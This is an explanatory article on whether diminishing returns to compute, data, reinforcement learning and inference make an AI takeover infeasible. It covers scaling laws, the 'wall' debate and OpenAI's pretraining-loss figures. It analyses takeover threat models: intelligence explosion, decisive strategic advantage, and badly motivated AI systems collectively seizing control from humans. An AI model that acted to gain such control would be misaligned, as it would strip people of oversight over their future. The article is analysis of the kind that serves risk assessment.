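# Diminishing returns in AI progress and the feasibility of AI takeover

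## The argument that AI progress will run out before takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. The nearest official term is "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think that outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

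People who expect that AI will never become capable enough to take over often argue that its progress has diminishing returns. On this view, AI has improved quickly because its developers found many easy improvements, which a field can make only once. These are running out, so each further improvement will take more effort than the last, and progress will flatten before any system is capable enough to take over. Another version of the argument grants that AI may become far more intelligent than people, but holds that the extra intelligence soon stops adding power. A brilliant machine would still have to overcome governments and armies, and its intelligence may be of limited use against them.

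An input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the one before. For example, a second hour of revision for an exam usually adds fewer marks than the first. Output can still grow without limit, but each equal gain takes more input than the last.

Capability means what an AI system can do, not what people have given it the means or permission to do. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in listing three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has or can gain the access it needs to do harm. Diminishing returns mainly affect capability and what it can achieve, not how a capable system would behave.

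### Good's explosion and Hanania's objection

The argument that AI progress will run out is directed against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) put in its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already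 described the same "explosion", with Utopia and the extermination of the human race as the possible results.

Later writers use "intelligence explosion" for runaway progress in which AI improves AI and each improvement comes faster than the last. Good's paragraph gives no rate for this. A better designer can design a better machine, but whether an explosion follows depends on how much better the machine is and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity, addressed this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper examines the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", the return a system gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of a rapid explosion have never properly supported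 the growth they assume.

Richard Hanania, a political writer, made a different version of the objection in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023). The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity for raw material. Hanania thinks "the biggest problem" with such scenarios is their assumption that intelligence has no seriously diminishing returns. He suggests that most problems are either so easy that extra intelligence is wasted on them or so hard that it hardly helps. The essay states the objection clearly, but Hanania describes his confidence as "pretty low" and himself as a complete novice on AI.

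Good and Hanania could both be right, because they are making claims about different uses of intelligence, Good about designing machines and Hanania about conquering states. A machine might improve its successors very quickly and still find politics too hard to master.

### How developers turn resources into capability

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and requires data, skilled labour and, above all, compute (computation and the chips that perform it).

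In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly after each error. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers track it by the pretraining loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen.

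Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards outputs that score well, which makes similar outputs more likely. RL especially suits mathematics and programming, because a computer can often check the answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, reports that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more.

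Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often let it solve harder problems. Inference compute can also run more copies of a model at once. Developers can therefore spend additional money in several ways, and returns can fall steeply for one while staying steady for another.

### Three claims that people run together

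Talk of diminishing returns in AI can mean any of the following:

1. Each further unit of input buys less capability than the one before.
2. Progress over time is slowing.
3. Further progress would not matter much, because extra capability brings little extra power.

There is plenty of evidence that returns per unit of input are falling. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Among the largest models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points, and the curve levels off near 95%. The pattern predates language models. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts in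 the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks the intelligence of computers grew by the same factor.

Part of the flattening comes from the choice of scale. An exam score cannot pass 100%, so its curve has to level off. Yet small gains near the top can make a large difference in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it can take about 10 steps in a row before its chance of a flawless run drops to 90%. At 99.9%, it can take about 105 steps, roughly ten times as many.

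Even on a scale where returns clearly fall, progress over time need not slow down. Suppose that capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so that a system's score is 10 × log₁₀(compute), and suppose that compute grows tenfold a year:

| Year | Compute | Capability score | Points gained that year | Points per unit of compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
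| 2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.011 |

In a model where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability, growing compute tenfold a year raises capability by 10 points every year, even though the return on a unit of compute falls by nine tenths each year. If compute multiplies by g each year, the yearly gain is 10 × log₁₀(g), which is about 7 points for fivefold growth and about 3 for doubling. Progress in this model slows only when the growth rate of compute falls.

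Tenfold yearly growth is realistic if it includes better software. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and the compute that algorithms need for the same result falls to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten and call growth in "effective compute".

Measured capability has also risen roughly linearly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability, has risen at the frontier by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These trends only loosely fit a logarithmic relationship between compute and capability. Models without reasoning have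 gained only 6 points a year, so much of the frontier's faster rise comes from a new way of using compute, not just from more of the old inputs.

AI progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns if AI systems help with the research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a model in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. The model's capability index still takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point and only about 3 more to reach the top, because better AI makes the research more productive. These figures depend on the chosen settings and are not a forecast.

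Falling returns could slow AI progress because money, and the physical inputs it buys, are limited. In the logarithmic example, each equal step costs ten times as much as the last, and no industry can pay for that indefinitely. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a frontier training run at roughly $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If investors see too little revenue, they may stop paying, and progress would then slow even though the technical relation between compute and capability had not changed. Their report includes scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These range from a stall to a sharp acceleration, and the OECD judged all of them plausible. The report compares the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and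 then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Whether further progress would matter is a separate question. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which implies diminishing returns. He also asserted that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, which would make ever larger investments worthwhile. He offered no data for this claim, and his company depends on it being true. The economist Noah Smith takes nearly the opposite view. He wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026 that AI is improving rapidly in every cognitive domain, but he takes seriously the idea that intelligence as such has little further to go beyond the human level. He still expects large effects, partly because owners of data centres can run as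 many copies of an AI as their hardware allows.

### The four links a takeover would need

For AI to take over through superior intelligence, resources have to produce capability, and capability has to speed up AI research, which produces more capability. Capability also has to bring power in the world, and that power has to be enough for decisive control. Diminishing returns could cause any of these steps to fail, though what counts as failure differs from step to step.

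Diminishing returns make each gain in capability take more resources, but they do not by themselves stop progress. AI would fall short of the capability a takeover requires if money, data or energy ran out first, or if capability had a ceiling below that level. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. They leave open whether capability will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between as effective compute increases. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, that would bring ten more gains of equal size, so a sceptic has to argue either that some of those gains will not happen or that ten are too few for a takeover.

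The idea that more capable AI would speed up AI research comes from Good. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), identified the assumption it depends on, which he called the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how this might fail, with a 10% increase in intelligence yielding only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point. If every generation instead gained 10%, fifty generations would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly research problems become harder relative to the researchers' abilities. Takeover might also be possible without an intelligence explosion, though it would take longer, if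 ordinary growth in resources raised capability far enough.

Capability and power are easy to confuse because "intelligence" can mean both skill at designing AI and skill at getting one's way. Chalmers listed the capacity "to take over the world" among those that need not amplify themselves, and pointed out that such a capacity will explode only to the extent that it correlates with a self-amplifying one. Hanania's objection concerns that correlation. If the outcomes that matter in politics and war depend mostly on chance, physical resources or other people's consent, a system could double its skill at mathematics and gain almost no power. Access also matters, since a system that controls bank accounts or computer networks can do more with the same ability than one that only answers questions.

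To gain decisive control, an AI system needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, and its opponents may have AI of their own. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute fall steeply enough for the capabilities of rival models to converge. It concludes that even a company that scales its models exponentially faster than others would eventually have little advantage. This result depends on how fast returns fall. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, as in the table above, a leader whose compute grew tenfold a year would pull 3 points further ahead each year of a rival whose compute grew fivefold. Convergence requires returns that fall faster than that, as they do when capability approaches a ceiling.

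Convergence would also protect people only against a single dominant system. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the risk to human survival as a set of badly motivated systems "taking control over the future from humans". If many such systems reach similar strength and none serves human interests, people could still lose control to them as a group.

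## How returns to compute, data and training diminish

Pretraining offers the most exact measurements of diminishing returns in AI, because one number, the loss, tracks its progress. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss followed a power law in each input, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cut the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as the other inputs were plentiful. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute, if spent in the best way, by about 3%. Kaplan and colleagues noted that power laws of this kind mean diminishing returns.

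### The scaling law, term by term

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work uses. It splits the loss L into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are positive constants that come from the fit.

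- E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor would make this much error, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks towards zero as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from limited training. It shrinks towards zero as the model sees more text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. A new fit to 240 data points reconstructed from a published chart gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

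These constants can be used to calculate how fast returns fall. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their theory, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075. Adding these to the irreducible loss gives a predicted loss of 1.974, which corresponds to the same average uncertainty about the next token as a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens. At the irreducible loss, the number would be about 6.2.

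Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations. A developer with ten times the compute can therefore multiply both the model size and the data by about 3.2, and the formula gives:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | – |
| 10 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
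| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that is still removable, so each gain is two thirds as large as the one before. Returns diminish faster here than in the previous section's logarithmic example, where every tenfold increase brought the same gain. The figures in the lower rows are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the models used in the fit.

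Returns diminish even faster if only one input grows. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the 700-billion-parameter model in the table. But the formula is least accurate in such lopsided cases. *Skaling*, a study from Meta (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than a sum of separate terms predicts. Its formula, L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, adds an exponent k that makes the two terms interact, which cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Returns still diminish under this formula, and balance between the inputs matters more.

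### What it costs to halve the loss

A simpler formula relates loss to compute alone and leaves out the irreducible part. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. A second halving would take another factor of a million, or a trillion in all. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the first halving would take between eight and nine years.

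This result depends heavily on leaving out the irreducible part of the loss. In the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, 1.817 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. But halving the reducible part would take only about 49 times more compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fits without an irreducible term can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

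*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports two scaling-law fits to a single set of training runs. The fit without an irreducible term had an exponent of 0.044, which implies that halving the loss would take about 7 million times more compute. The fit with an irreducible term had an exponent of 0.065, which implies that halving the reducible part of the loss would take about 43,000 times more. The slope also changed with scale, from about 0.115 for small runs to about 0.032 for large ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore recommends reading such a law as a description of only the range that researchers have measured.

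Halving the loss takes a million times more compute, while halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times more. A sceptic could cite the first figure and an optimist the second, but neither measures how much more the resulting model can do.

### Why a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens need little intelligence to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on reasoning, such as the result of a calculation in the middle of a page. A model that gives the right token a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6 on that token, while a model that gives it a 100% chance has a loss of zero. Learning to do the reasoning would therefore lower the average loss by only 0.0046, less than a tenth of the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table above.

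Kaplan and colleagues expected something like this, writing that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared the loss to an economy's smooth growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. They also pointed out that adding random tokens to every text would raise a model's loss without making the model any worse. The distance from the irreducible loss would then be a more meaningful measure, and even a small decrease in that distance might represent a large improvement.

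Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) that much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining compute by a factor of a million. In the simple formula, an increase of that size halves the loss. GPT-1 was of interest mainly to researchers, while GPT-4 could write working programs and discuss almost any subject. Few people who used both models would call this a poor return on the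 extra compute, although it looks like one when judged by the loss alone.

Falling loss does not guarantee new abilities on every task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. These top scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On the lower half of such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by more than the last one did, and the gains start to shrink only after the midpoint.

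The curves for four of the six benchmarks hardly moved over time, so a model's pretraining compute largely determined the best score it could reach. The clearest exception was mathematics, where the best scores at a fixed amount of compute kept rising as developers improved their methods. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with only pretraining were close to the top scores on tests of knowledge but well below them on reasoning, which leaves much more for later training to add in reasoning.

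### The limited supply of human text

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of extra pretraining compute is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, so the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or roughly 3,000-fold in a decade. Ord puts the training data of GPT-4 at about ten trillion tokens. At that rate, a model ten years later would need more than 30 quadrillion, and people do not write nearly fast enough to supply it.

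Adding training text also has diminishing returns. In the refitted formula, each doubling of the text shrinks the data term by 22%. At ten trillion tokens that term is 0.037, so another ten trillion would lower the loss by about 0.008. Lowering it by the same amount again would take at least another 20 trillion.

Developers can stretch the supply of text in several ways. One is to use better text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on DeepSeek's models which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality data. Another is to build models that look up documents while they work, and Hoffmann and colleagues mention a case where this had the effect of about ten times more training data. Developers can also enlarge only the model, but the loss then approaches a floor set by the available text, as in the example of the infinitely large model. None of these measures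 makes the supply grow 2.2-fold every year, so a shortage of text would eventually make pretraining a worse investment even for a company with unlimited chips.

### How little each unit of reinforcement learning teaches

Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because the model generates its own attempts and a program scores them. But the model learns very little from each attempt. Ord's article for Oxford AIGI estimates the amount in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question.

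In pretraining, a model learns from every token. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes roughly 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a token at the start of training. Later, the model can predict most of the text from context, and Ord estimates that each token then carries about 3 bits of new information.

In RL on tasks that a computer marks as right or wrong, the model has to finish the whole attempt before it learns anything, and the mark carries at most 1 bit of information. Reasoning models were already writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses at a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. The mark carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds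 99% of the time, the mark carries about 0.08 bits on average, because success was already likely. Training a fairly good model to be highly reliable is therefore especially slow by this measure.

Ord gives several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and actual learning may fall short of them by different amounts in pretraining and RL. Graded marks for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some bits are also worth more than others. For example, whether a proof works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A fixed disadvantage in information per token, however large, would not make returns diminish faster. If RL always taught a ten-thousandth as much per token as pretraining, every gain would take 10,000 times as many tokens, but the tenth gain would take no more tokens relative to the first than it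 does in pretraining. Returns diminish faster only if the information per token keeps shrinking during training, as it does when developers move on to longer tasks.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates these returns from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later chart that continued the curve to the successor model, o3, roughly agreed, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

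Ord combined this with earlier estimates that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in training. A hundredfold increase in pretraining is about what separated each GPT model from the next, up to GPT-4. The rough costs of one such step are:

| Input | Increase needed for one GPT-sized step | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100-fold | Once |
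| Inference compute | 1,000-fold | At every use |
| RL compute | 1,000,000-fold | Once |

At first, developers could scale up RL with little effect on total training compute, because RL used so little of it. Suppose that RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining, a rise of 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the compute used for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading laboratories were close to this point. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training now match or exceed pretraining, so scaling up RL probably now adds much more to total compute than it did at first.

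Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In a much smaller-scale experiment that Epoch AI cites, an improved RL algorithm gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while RL was a tiny part of its costs. The million-fold figure is even less certain, because it is the product of several rough estimates. Ord's point about the lost discount is more reliable, because it depends only on the sizes of the two budgets.

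### Inference compute and its recurring bill

The returns to inference compute look better in Ord's charts, but they diminish too. Suppose 100 times more inference compute raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, and the score rises in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Gaining the first 30 points might then raise the price of an answer from $1 to $10, and gaining the next 30 would raise it to $100. Near 100% the curve flattens, so each further point takes an even larger multiple of compute.

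A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of users, but inference costs money at every use. In one of Ord's examples, the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they were built from but used chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, so whoever ran them paid most of the cost of their better performance. Ord also doubts that longer reasoning counts as greater intelligence, because it gives the model more time on a problem without changing its ability at each step.

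Epoch AI accepts much of this but finds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

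The decline may slow, because very small models may be unable to support general abilities, and those that learn by imitating larger ones are often brittle in ways that benchmarks miss. The decline also lowers the price of existing AI abilities, while the newest ones remain expensive. A high price per use is a much greater obstacle to an AI product with millions of customers than to a project that needs an answer only once, such as designing a better training method.

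### One-off gains

Some past improvement in AI came from correcting mistakes, and a field can correct each mistake only once. For example, web pages contain many copies of the same text. A developer who removes the duplicates stops wasting compute on repetition, but gains nothing by removing them again.

The balance of model size to data is a better documented case. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Many developers did something similar, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 was best. They traced the earlier error partly to a training setting that made short runs look worse than they should have. By the refitted formula, correcting the balance helped about as much as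 doubling the compute. Their model, Chinchilla, was also four times smaller than Gopher, which made it much cheaper to run.

The correction also removed an apparent limit on performance. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their trends contradicted each other beyond around a trillion parameters and 9 × 10^23 operations, where the compute trend predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing data could support. They conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance around that point, give or take a factor of ten. Ord estimates that pretraining more recent models takes around 10^25 operations, more than ten times as many. The conflict came mostly from adding too little data. If data grow with the square root of compute, the data-limited loss falls with an exponent of about 0.048, close to the 0.050 for compute, so the two trends hardly conflict.

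This correction may itself be incomplete. Videau and colleagues calculated the best ratio of tokens to parameters with their own formula and the older one, and the results differed by a factor of 100 at the scale of frontier models. Their formula followed the measured trend more closely, so a developer who relied on the older one might still gain by switching.

The early growth of RL was also a one-off gain. Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion between RL and pretraining compute, this improved models by about as much as one GPT generation, which would have taken 100 times more compute with pretraining alone. Developers can't repeat this gain with RL because RL is no longer a small share of training.

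### The case that scaling is running out

People who think AI progress is nearly exhausted can cite this list as evidence. Their case took shape in late 2024, when news organisations reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs, and commentators began to speak of a "wall". OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. According to Ord's Oxford AIGI article, it used ten times more pretraining than its predecessor, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. GPT-5 came out that August and disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

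Ord drew the most careful version of the argument from these events. He argued that pretraining had stalled, that RL had carried progress further only while it used little compute, and that inference compute only gives a model more time. The field may therefore have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". He thought one more tenfold increase in RL might still bring a jump beyond GPT-5, but that every step after that would be too expensive. A step as large as one between GPT generations, made through RL alone, would require about five years of the world's electricity and a million times the total training compute of Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips.

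The disappointing releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are weaker evidence that the scaling trend broke than they seemed. GPT-4.5 had ten times more pretraining than its predecessor, whereas earlier generations had each had about a hundred times more. That is half a step on a logarithmic scale, so the scaling law predicts a modest improvement. Ord found that o3 could match GPT-5 on two benchmarks by using about three times as many tokens, which is what he would expect from ten times more RL. Neither release shows what another hundredfold increase in pretraining would do. The loss curves that laboratories have published are more direct evidence of whether the trend broke than the public's reaction to a product.

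The most recent version of the case comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but finds that it "is running into data and compute constraints". *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that new high-quality data are scarce and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", which matters because investors fund the next step in scaling.

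The headline of Constantin's article makes a stronger claim than the panel does. Smith reports that the panel sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and inference compute, and Constantin reports that it also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Its report supports the claim that the old approach is yielding diminishing returns, but the panel does not predict that AI will stop improving.

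### Whether another input will take over

The usual reply to the exhaustion argument is that whenever returns to one input have fallen, developers have found another to scale. They added data when ever larger models became a poor use of compute, then turned to RL and longer reasoning when gains from pretraining slowed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described this as normal, saying that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit". The best evidence for this view is the sharp rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index after the first reasoning models appeared.

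However, developers have shifted to a new input only twice, over a few years, and both shifts had advantages that a third might lack. Developers could increase data and RL at little expense because they had neglected both. A third input would have to be useful but neglected today, and there are presumably fewer of these as laboratories spend more on research. All the inputs so far also draw on the same supply of chips and money. RL could grow a million-fold within a training budget dominated by pretraining, but an input that starts at half the budget can at most double unless the budget grows.

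However, pretraining made reinforcement learning (RL) more valuable. Ord notes that before language models, game-playing systems trained by RL became superhuman at one game but could do almost nothing else. Pretraining supplied the breadth they lacked, which RL could then build on. He suspects that RL will still produce narrower gains than pretraining did, concentrated in the subjects that laboratories choose to train on. If so, improving a wide range of abilities will take more resources than improving mathematics and programming. That would hold back an AI system that needed to be good at everything, but not necessarily one that mainly needed to be good at AI research.

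Some progress is possible without finding a new input. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes just under three years to grow a hundredfold, the increase between earlier GPT generations. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the trend Genewein and colleagues use, the equivalent of a hundredfold increase takes about 20 months. This estimate already includes diminishing returns, because it counts progress in hundredfold steps. A developer would still need about ten times as much text, or a good substitute, for each hundredfold increase in actual compute. Investors would have to keep paying for the chips, and researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms even if good ideas become harder to find.

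## Whether AI progress slowed or sped up between 2023 and 2026

AI progress sped up between 2023 and 2026 on most measures, though at different times. General capability began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Pretraining at OpenAI improved little for almost three years after GPT-4, then improved quickly in 2026. The evidence comes mainly from three measures: pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which is based on task length. Each leaves out something important, and critics dispute how well any of them reflects the work AI can do outside tests.

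### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

Laboratories usually keep the pretraining loss of their leading models secret, because competitors could use it to judge how well pretraining is going. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published his company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a program to predict a very large body of data, so progress at prediction is central to progress in AI. He also wanted developers to agree on common limits for the loss, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

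To compute the loss, a developer tests the model on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer looks up the probability of "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The average over all the tokens is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gave three tokens in a row probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%, its average loss would be 0.84, which is as uncertain as choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

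OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of unseen text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens, respectively. They are much lower than Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they can't be compared with it.

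In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. According to this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026.

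In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. As he reads the chart, GPT-4.5 was the only real improvement in that time, and the steady gains resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. People who spoke of a "wall" in late 2024 were therefore partly right about OpenAI's pretraining, but wrong about what it meant for the products. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 scores 153, so OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss stayed almost the same.

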